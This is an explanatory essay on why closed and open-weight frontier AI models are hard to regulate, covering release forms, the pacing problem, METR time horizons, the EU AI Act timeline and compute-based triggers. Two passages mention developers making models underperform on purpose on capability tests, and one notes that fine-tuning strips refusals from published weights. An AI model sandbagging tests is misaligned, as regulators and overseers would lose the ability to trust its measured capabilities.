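# Why closed and open-weight frontier AI models are both hard to regulate while the technology changes fast

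## What closed and open-weight models are, and the argument to be tested

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It can be closed or open-weight. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a partner runs, and customers send it requests through a website, an app or their own code. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. The developer of an open-weight model publishes it as a download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change it. Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China; *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

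Governments have been writing rules for frontier AI models since about 2023, and a common complaint is that the technology changes too fast for the rules to work. This complaint conflates two difficulties. Regulators see mostly what a closed model's developer discloses, and nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model after release or monitor how people use them.

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

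A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them with whatever the user types. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, using a huge body of text and other data, until the model's output is useful. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model without paying to train it again.

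Running a model means loading its weights into the memory of specialised chips, which use them to process the input. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirement at 11 chips, or 12 for the longest inputs. Storing each weight in one byte reduces the minimum to 8. At roughly $25,000 each, the chips cost between $200,000 and $300,000, excluding servers and electricity.

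Most hobbyists cannot afford that, but a mid-sized company easily can. People who cannot buy the chips can rent them from a cloud provider, and much smaller models run on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues therefore distinguish availability from access. A published model is available to everybody at once, but the number of people who can use its full capabilities depends on hardware, skill and documentation.

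### What a developer gives up by publishing

Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the developer or its partner controls, so the developer can record what customers ask, block some requests and cut off customers. Anthropic automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The developer can also fix a fault for all its customers at once, because none of them has their own copy, and it can withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models worldwide after the US Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners' access to them, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

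A developer that publishes the weights loses these powers over every copy that people download. The copies run on other people's machines, so the developer cannot see the requests. Anyone with a copy can remove the trained-in refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training that costs a small fraction of the original training. People can also keep the old version after the developer releases a corrected one. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who saved the file can still run it and share it.

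The developer of a closed model can control its use but may neglect to do so. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, pointed out that a closed model loses its safety advantage without adequate monitoring or enforcement. It also said that it was hard to tell how often developers achieved that advantage in practice. Theft can remove the advantage too. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would have a more capable model than most published ones, without any of the precautions the developer might have taken before releasing it deliberately.

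Some models are available in both forms. DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model and also sold access to it on its own servers. It could monitor and ban customers who used its servers, but it had no control over people who downloaded the weights. For a regulator, whether a usable copy has left the developer's control therefore matters more than how most customers access the model.

### Open-weight, open-source and the forms in between

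People often call open-weight models "open source", but most published models don't meet the definition of open-source AI issued by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The AI definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models, for instance, fall short because Meta released them without the training code and under a licence that restricts use.

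The distinction matters for regulation because weights contain no readable record of how the developer made the model. A regulator can download an open-weight model and test it, but still has to ask the developer what data went into it and what went wrong during training. So publishing the weights does not remove the information problem that people usually associate with closed models.

Licences are a weak substitute for technical control because a developer can enforce them only against people it can identify and sue. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

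Access to a model can range from use only inside the developer's organization to full public release of all its components. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale of seven. The table condenses the two scales and adds what the developer can still do at each level. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

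| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted application | Type requests into an app | Monitor, filter, ban, patch, withdraw | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own software | The same | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's servers | The same | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
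| Weights under a restrictive licence | Download, run and alter the model | Sue those who break the terms | Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Weights, code and data, freely usable | All of that, and study how the developer made it | Publish a newer version and hope that people adopt it | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

The large step is from the fourth row to the fifth, because a developer can tighten the terms whenever it likes in the first four rows but cannot do so from the fifth row on.

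Developers can also vary who gets access and when. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, and studied possible harms between the stages. Release to selected partners works well as long as they use the model on the developer's servers, because the developer can revoke access. Giving partners the weights is riskier. Solaiman called this gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because recipients can send the weights to others, though it does put some obstacle in the way. Weights can also leak before a planned release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises the possibility of weights that only verified users can obtain, for approved purposes, but such a scheme would have to solve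 the same leakage problem.

### What a regulator needs

*The Government of Risk* (2001), by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, divides the regulation of any risk into setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour (summarised in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review*, 2019). In practice, a regulator needs a definition of what it regulates, a way to find out what is happening, and somebody it can give orders to. It also needs enough time for its orders to take effect before the facts change and the standard no longer fits them.

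Car safety meets all four needs fairly well. The law can define a car, inspectors can test one, the manufacturer is easy to locate and can recall a faulty model, and next year's cars will be much like this year's. Frontier AI meets them less well. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for government standards on the most capable models, described much of the trouble. It names three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, harm from a model in use is difficult to prevent, and models can spread rapidly. An appendix discusses how hard it is to write a legal definition.

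### The argument in five premises

The claim that both kinds of model are hard to regulate can be set out as follows.

1. Capability changes faster than governments make rules.
2. Any fixed definition of the target soon misfires.
3. With closed models, the regulator depends on information that the developer holds.
4. With open-weight models, there is no point of control after release.
5. The two kinds are close enough in capability that each weakens the rules for the other.

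Therefore both closed and open-weight frontier models are hard to regulate.

The premise about speed is the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than law. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities that improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Speed alone would do little damage if a law could describe its target in terms that stayed accurate, but the premise about definitions is that any such description will go out of date. The standard example is the compute threshold, the amount of training compute (arithmetic operations used in training) above which legal duties begin. Developers have since learned to improve a model's results by letting it do more computing while it answers, and none of that computing counts towards the threshold. The word "any" in this premise is open to challenge, because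 a legislature could let an agency revise the definition every few months, or attach the duties to something more stable than the model.

For closed models, the argument is only that the regulator depends on the developer for information. Bengio and colleagues write that developers know the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests, while outsiders often do not. Leading companies also use models internally that are more capable than the ones they sell. A law can order a company to disclose all this, but the regulator would still need some way to check that the disclosure was complete.

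The premise about open weights is defensible only in a narrower form, that no one can reach all the copies of a published model from a single point. Most people who want such a model download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban could reach those companies, as a commentary in Tech Policy Press argues. Removing a model from the main platforms helps a great deal if the danger comes from large numbers of casual users, but it may achieve almost nothing against one determined group with a saved copy. Copies also cross borders, which is one reason why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing open-weight models as an area of mutual interest between countries.

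The fifth premise connects the two difficulties. According to *Media Monitor*, open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so restricting a dangerous capability to closed models may only delay its spread. Developers can also train an open-weight model on the outputs of a stronger closed one, a method known as distillation, so the security of closed models affects how good open-weight models become. The premise depends on the measured gap. If the gap grew to several years, the premise would fail, and a government could regulate closed models strictly and leave open-weight ones alone as too weak to worry about.

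The argument concludes only that both kinds of model are hard to regulate, not that regulating them is impossible. "Hard" means that for each kind, at least one thing a regulator needs is missing or expensive to obtain. A rule that reaches most developers, or delays a dangerous release by half a year, can still be worth having. One successful rule would refute the claim that nobody can regulate these models, but it would not refute the claim that regulating them is hard unless the success was cheap and repeatable.

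### The main positions

People who disagree sharply about policy support the premises about information and release. In July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter against restrictions on open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories conceded that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace. They also objected that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open-weight models may carry a higher risk because it is very difficult to guard them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw them.

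There are five main proposals. Some people would regulate models, as *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends, with safety standards and risk assessments for each sufficiently capable system. Others would regulate companies, with duties such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection that apply whatever model the company is working on. Others would regulate uses. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) takes a mixed version of this view, in which developers, distributors, product builders and users each answer for the decisions they control. The signatories of the July letter would leave open weights unrestricted and tie protections to demonstrated harms. Anthropic would require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt weaker ones.

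Both sides have commercial interests. Companies that sell closed models stand to gain if governments scrutinise open-weight ones. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, have warned of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest firms from competitors. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from free models. The camps are also less fixed than the Axios headline suggests. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), OpenAI later signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

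## How far law lags behind capability

Years before ChatGPT, lawyers complained that rules could not keep up with nanotechnology, DNA sequencing and the internet. Much of the vocabulary for discussing AI law comes from those debates.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The usual reference for the pacing problem, in which law falls behind technology, is Gary Marchant's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that technology was accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts were, if anything, slowing down. This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under no rules.

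A chapter in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), traces the gap to two causes. The first is that legislators write laws as if circumstances won't change. In 1990 the US Congress imposed requirements on smoggy states based on how far each exceeded the existing ozone limit, even though under the same statute the Environmental Protection Agency had to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense. The second cause is that institutions take too long to correct their rules. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon suspected that at least half of all chemicals would do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the clause until 1996.

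People often confuse the pacing problem with the Collingridge dilemma. Margan describes both in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries. According to David Collingridge, a technology is easy to control in its early days, but nobody can yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the economy depends on the technology and it is hard to control.

The pacing problem is distinct from the Collingridge dilemma. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the dilemma, because its members would not know what rules to write while the technology was new. Faster rule-making can even make the dilemma worse if it leads legislators to act when they know least.

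Frontier AI illustrates both the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma. Legal definitions going out of date is a pacing problem, and so is the speed with which open-weight models match closed ones, which limits how long a rule for closed models alone can do any good. Regulators' ignorance of what happens inside AI companies resembles the early half of the Collingridge dilemma, except that the developer already has much of the missing information. Publishing weights is an extreme case of the late half, because a technology normally takes years to become entrenched, but within days a popular model can be impossible to recall. Testing before release is an attempt to escape the dilemma by learning a model's effects while control is still easy. An emergency order against a closed model avoids the delay of legislation, but the officials who issue it may know very little about the model.

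### How fast capability grows

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They paid skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long each task took. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

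A model with a two-hour horizon is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that this person is more like a new hire than an employee who knows the project. The 50% is an average, and the chance of success varies among tasks of the same length. On tasks of about two hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

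The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, the latter measured on a newer and harder set of tasks.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months, which is about tenfold in 12 months and a hundredfold in 24. This calculation assumes the trend stays constant and is not a forecast. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon grows by factors of about 3 and 11 over the same periods.

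A hundredfold longer time horizon does not make a model a hundred times as useful or as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Estimates for single models are rough. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

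The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could also change the doubling time.

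*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism. It compares an extrapolation of METR's trend at 80% success with data OpenAI and Google have published on how well AI handles their own staff's work, which is messier than a benchmark. The extrapolation gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

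If Naam is right, tenfold growth a year badly overstates the change in ordinary office work. It may overstate the change in danger by less, because some of the abilities that worry governments, such as finding flaws in software, are more like METR's tasks than like office work, in that the model can check whether an attack succeeded. Even a doubling time of seven months is short compared with the life of a major statute, so the case for a pacing problem doesn't depend on the fastest estimate.

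### How fast law moves

The European Union's AI Act fell behind the technology while legislators were still negotiating it. The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. As Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out, the proposal did not define general-purpose AI or anticipate models like the one behind ChatGPT.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
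| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2022 | Member governments adopt their position and leave most detail on general-purpose AI for later | 20 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, with duties for developers of general-purpose models | 26 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that includes such duties | 32 |
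| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin | 63 |
| August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 | 75 |

The late addition of general-purpose models to the EU AI Act nearly failed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves, and the dispute ran into the last days of negotiation.

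In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member governments provisionally agreed to move most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. They kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

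So more than five years passed between the proposal and the power to fine the developer of a general-purpose model. At seven months per doubling, the time horizon would double nine times in that period, growing about 500-fold. But legislators chose to make two of those years a transition period, so that companies had time to comply and the Commission had time to hire staff, and they could have made it shorter.

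New York's RAISE Act, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, moved faster than the EU's AI Act. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, and the governor signed it that December. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The whole process takes 22 months, including about a year between signature and effect, which is long enough for roughly one tenfold increase at the current rate. It helps that the law covers only a few companies and requires mainly disclosure, while the AI Act covers thousands of companies in 27 countries.

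### Whether the lag does harm

Slow legislation matters only if it leads to harm that a timely law would have prevented. Several critics of early AI regulation doubt that such harm is likely.

Some writers point out that AI companies already operate under a great deal of law. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, counts more than 500 AI-related regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, in addition to consumer protection and product recall powers. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, trust the common law, which judges develop case by case. A company that knowingly keeps publishing false and damaging statements is liable for defamation whether a person or a language model wrote them. Standards such as "due care" don't need to be amended when a new model appears.

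This argument makes a good case that frontier AI is already subject to law, and that the lag is in laws written specifically for AI. Relying on existing law works best for harms that are frequent, limited and possible to compensate. Courts act slowly, and after the damage is done. In the US antitrust case against Microsoft, the appeals court complained that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, which it called an eternity in the computer industry. Dickinson and Frazier accept that courts can be slow but prefer this to locking in mistakes. However, when a harm is rare and very large, judges have no earlier cases to learn from, and the developer may be unable to pay for it. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, adds that liability is harder to assign when AI agents act on their own. Broadly worded laws can also become outdated. Dickinson and Frazier themselves cite the US Copyright Act of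 1976, which covers media "now known or later developed", but courts have struggled to apply it to works made with AI.

Rinehart also argues that waiting is itself valuable. The idea comes from finance, where a "real option" is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that postpones building a factory until it knows how much demand there is avoids building the wrong one. A regulator that waits can likewise use its authority when it knows more.

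An example with invented numbers shows what this argument depends on. Suppose a rule would bring a benefit of 100 if a feared risk is real and a loss of 60 if it is not, both cases are equally likely, and a year of waiting would settle the question. Passing a permanent rule now is worth 20 on average (half of 100 minus half of 60). Waiting, and then passing the rule only if the risk is real, is worth 50 minus half of L, where L is the harm done during the year if the risk is real. Waiting is therefore better if L is below 60. If the rule instead expires after a year unless legislators renew it, so that a mistaken rule causes a loss of only 10, acting now is worth 45 and waiting is better only if L is below 10.

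The case for waiting is strong when little can go wrong in the meantime and a bad rule would be hard to remove. Rinehart estimates neither the harm that waiting could allow nor the difficulty of removing a rule. The argument also assumes that the regulator can still act later. This is roughly true of a closed model, which its developer can restrict or withdraw, but once someone has published a dangerous model's weights, the regulator can do much less. Leicht thinks the evidence may come too late for closed models as well, because a new training method can raise capabilities suddenly, before any effect on jobs or crime is visible. Rinehart replies that detection matters more than prevention for the most extreme risks. But detection needs information from developers, which is a reason to pass disclosure rules early even while postponing others.

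Dickinson and Frazier worry mainly that early rules entrench mistakes. They call statutes "sticky" because companies build compliance departments and business plans around them and then resist changes. Rules in large markets also spread elsewhere. California's flammability standard for furniture became the de facto national one, and potentially toxic flame retardants spread with it. In a similar example from AI, Leicht observes that EU legislators aimed the AI Act first at finished applications, then at large general-purpose models, and that developers changed their methods again soon after each adjustment. These changes especially undermined rules tied to training compute.

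The Delaney Clause, which stayed in force for 38 years, shows that this worry is justified. But having no rules can entrench mistakes too. Margan describes companies that grow quickly where the law is unclear, until they have so many users that a ban is politically impossible, a strategy associated with Uber. The AI Act has also been easier to amend than its critics feared, since legislators agreed to change its timetable within two years of when it entered into force. That is limited evidence, because the change gave companies more time, and a proposal to tighten the Act would have met more resistance.

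On either doubling time, frontier models change substantially between the drafting of a statute and its enforcement, so the premise about speed holds despite the objections. The objections do show that this gap matters mainly where harm is hard to reverse, and that a hurried law can be worse than a late one.

### Remedies for slow law

Legislators can shorten the lag by writing broad duties into a statute and leaving the details to a document that is easier to change. The AI Act does this for general-purpose models. It requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice explains how. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show this another way.

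Work on the code began on September 30, 2024. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. They published three drafts, missed the Act's deadline of May 2, 2025 and finished on July 10, about three weeks before the duties began. The process took a little over nine months, which was quick for a legal text; the Act itself took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. But if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it still grows about sixfold in nine months.

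About two dozen companies signed the code within the first few weeks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's initial list of signatories included no Chinese developer. The code therefore covered closed models much better than open-weight ones, although Mistral, which publishes weights, signed it.

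The Commission's AI Office is supposed to review the code at least every two years. On the 3.6-month trend, two years brings a hundredfold change, so these reviews alone will not keep the code up to date. The drafters therefore made the companies responsible for more frequent updates. Signatories to the safety chapter have to reassess their own safety frameworks every year and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. These updates are probably the only part of the system that can keep pace with the technology, but the companies write the documents themselves, so their quality depends on the AI Office's ability to check them.

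Delegated rule-making is another remedy. EU law lets the Commission amend non-essential parts of a statute without repeating the full legislative process, unless Parliament or the member governments object. Verfassungsblog favoured a broad version for the AI Act, in which the Commission could have added whole new areas to the list of high-risk uses. The final text lets the Commission change particular uses but not the areas. It also lets the Commission revise the compute threshold for general-purpose models. Parliament and governments have three months to object and can extend this to six, so even an uncontested amendment usually takes about one doubling time, plus months of drafting. Wider powers would save more time, but they would let officials decide questions that many people think elected legislators should settle.

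A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Such clauses do more to remove bad rules than to speed up lawmaking. Dickinson and Frazier like them because a rule's supporters then have to produce evidence that it works. They also propose "sunrise" clauses, which delay a rule until the regulator has the staff and tests to enforce it. Leicht is sceptical of the related idea of rules that take effect once models reach a specified capability, because developers could make a model underperform on the test that triggers the rule.

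Scheduled reviews have a mixed record. California required one every two years for its 1990 mandate on zero-emission cars, and regulators adjusted the programme to what manufacturers could build, but with repeated delays and considerable uncertainty. Congress has done worse, and by 2008 every major US environmental statute was past its date for reauthorisation. The old texts stayed in force, whereas under a sunset clause they would have lapsed. If a frontier AI law lapsed in this way, there could be a period with no rule at all, during which a developer could lawfully publish weights that no later statute could recall.

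## What a rule can be attached to

A rule for frontier AI has to specify what makes it apply to a developer or user. Lawmakers have considered four triggers: the amount of computing used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, the size of the company that develops it, and the purpose it is used for. Rules for frontier models usually rely on training compute, which technical change has made less reliable than it has the other triggers.

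### Training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Developers train language models on text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the weights. This gives a simple estimate:

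C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of weights (also called parameters) and D the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times that amount. The usual American threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which President Biden used in a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. Llama 3.1 405B is well below that threshold. Both numbers are rough proxies for risk. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research shows that models become dangerous at 10^26.

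The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this formula, but developers can work from hardware records instead. To do so, they multiply the number of chips by the hours of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the chips reached. Either estimate may be off by up to 30%.

Lawmakers like training compute because developers have to budget for it before they start. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting to cross the EU's compute threshold, possibly before training begins. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. Caputo (2025) adds in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that for several years more compute and data improved models by roughly predictable amounts. Regulators could estimate what an unfinished model would be able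 to do, and they had only a few companies to watch.

Outsiders can check training compute more easily for open-weight models because anyone can count the weights in a published file. The developer still has to disclose the number of training tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, calculated Llama's compute directly. For closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it had to infer compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Claude 3 Opus, at an estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, could therefore be on either side of the EU line. Epoch thought another 22 models were below the line but could not be sure.

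Even an exact figure for training compute is a worse guide to capability than it used to be, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Alibaba trained its open-weight Qwen2.5 72B with about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, but Epoch's method would have put it at 1.5 × 10^25 based on its test results. Some of that difference may be error in the method, but better training also leads a model to score higher than its compute would suggest.

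Developers have also moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and the training program strengthens whatever worked. When governments first proposed compute thresholds, experts expected about 99% of training compute to go into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, later stages took 10 to 20%, according to industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan. Compute used in those stages counts towards the threshold, but many developers expect it to add more capability per operation than pretraining does, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in capability.

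Reasoning at run time further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because it adds nothing to training compute. OpenAI's o1 models do better with more time to work through a problem. The first versions came out in September 2024, the same month that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill built around the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI also released small versions, and o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1's release. Epoch AI thinks the mini models are probably below even the EU threshold.

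Small models can also be trained on the outputs of large ones. The European Commission counts the computing a developer uses to generate private training data, including data it later discards, but not the computing used to train the larger model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens, including one trillion generated by a model with 400 billion weights. The training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes about 0.8 × 10^24, at two operations per weight per token. The total is a fifth of the EU threshold.

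Counting the larger model's training as well would cause other problems, because the same training run could then count against hundreds of small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions. They ask whether lost work counts when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy. They also ask how to treat a model that keeps learning while customers use it, or an AI system over the threshold that invents a more efficient way to train its successor. The Commission has answered some of these questions, but American states could each answer them differently, so a model could be over the threshold in one state and under it in another.

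Fixed thresholds also come to cover too many models, because training runs keep growing. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. For the American threshold, Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these models will be far from the frontier by then.

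One possible fix is to count the computing a model does in use. Caputo suggests that cloud companies could report any customer who spends more on running a model than the developer spent on training it. The companies would then have to learn something about what their customers are doing, and Caputo warns that dangerous uses might not need unusual amounts of computing. Reporting would also work better for closed models, which run in large data centres, because no cloud company is involved when someone runs an open-weight model on their own chips.

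### Measured capability

A capability trigger applies to any model that can do certain things, such as complete a difficult hacking task or help a novice make a pathogen. Its advantage is that it's based directly on the danger. The EU's AI Act is formally a law of this kind, because its systemic risk category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced models". The 10^25 line only creates a presumption that a model is in that category. A developer above the line can contest the presumption with benchmark results showing that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, but not by arguing that safeguards make a capable model safe.

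The European Commission expects the level of capability required by the definition to rise as models improve. This keeps the definition up to date without anyone amending it, but makes it depend on how a model compares with the best models rather than on how dangerous it is. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous after better models come out. This matters most for open-weight models, which usually trail the best closed ones, because their developers could argue that these models are no longer among the most advanced.

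A fixed level of danger would avoid that problem, but regulators would need to measure it reliably. METR's range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was so wide that regulators could not have told whether the model exceeded a legal limit of eight hours. Scores also change with the time and tools that testers give a model, and developers could make their models underperform on purpose. Leicht thinks the alternative, an expert panel's judgement, would be too vague for companies to rely on.

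Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. Better tests would not remove this problem, and the public currently relies on developers to look. Dangerous abilities are also likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Danger can come from combining models, too. An agent that plans well but knows nothing about pathogens could work with a weaker model that knows about them, and separate tests of each might find little wrong.

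A mistaken test result is easier to correct for a closed model, because the developer can test again and restrict the model if it turns out to be more capable than expected. For an open-weight model, a test of the published version doesn't cover what others might add later. Testers would have to estimate what a skilled person could make the model do with further training and better tools, which is much harder.

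### The company

A company trigger, or entity-based trigger, regulates a developer because of its size or spending and covers its conduct as a whole. The fullest case for this approach came in July 2025 from Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, and Dean Ball, a policy researcher who joined the White House's science office soon after co-writing the proposal. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

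Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with other industries that American law regulates, and think it is more like banking than pharmaceuticals. Drug regulators approve products one at a time, since a drug takes years to develop and then stays the same. Banking and insurance rules depend largely on the institution, because financial products change constantly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Frontier AI products change every few months, but the list of companies that can afford to compete at the frontier changes slowly, and a legislator with no technical training can follow it.

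A company trigger also covers risks that don't belong to any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies, hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or use a powerful model internally in combination with others. Developers also constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a duty to report on each new model would lead to arguments about which ones count as new. A company trigger avoids this problem. Under the proposal, a large developer could instead report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities it has found in any of its models, and separately before any major decision that could cause severe harm.

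California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use training compute to identify frontier developers and then impose the main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only on those with large revenues.

| Rule | Test | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | In force |
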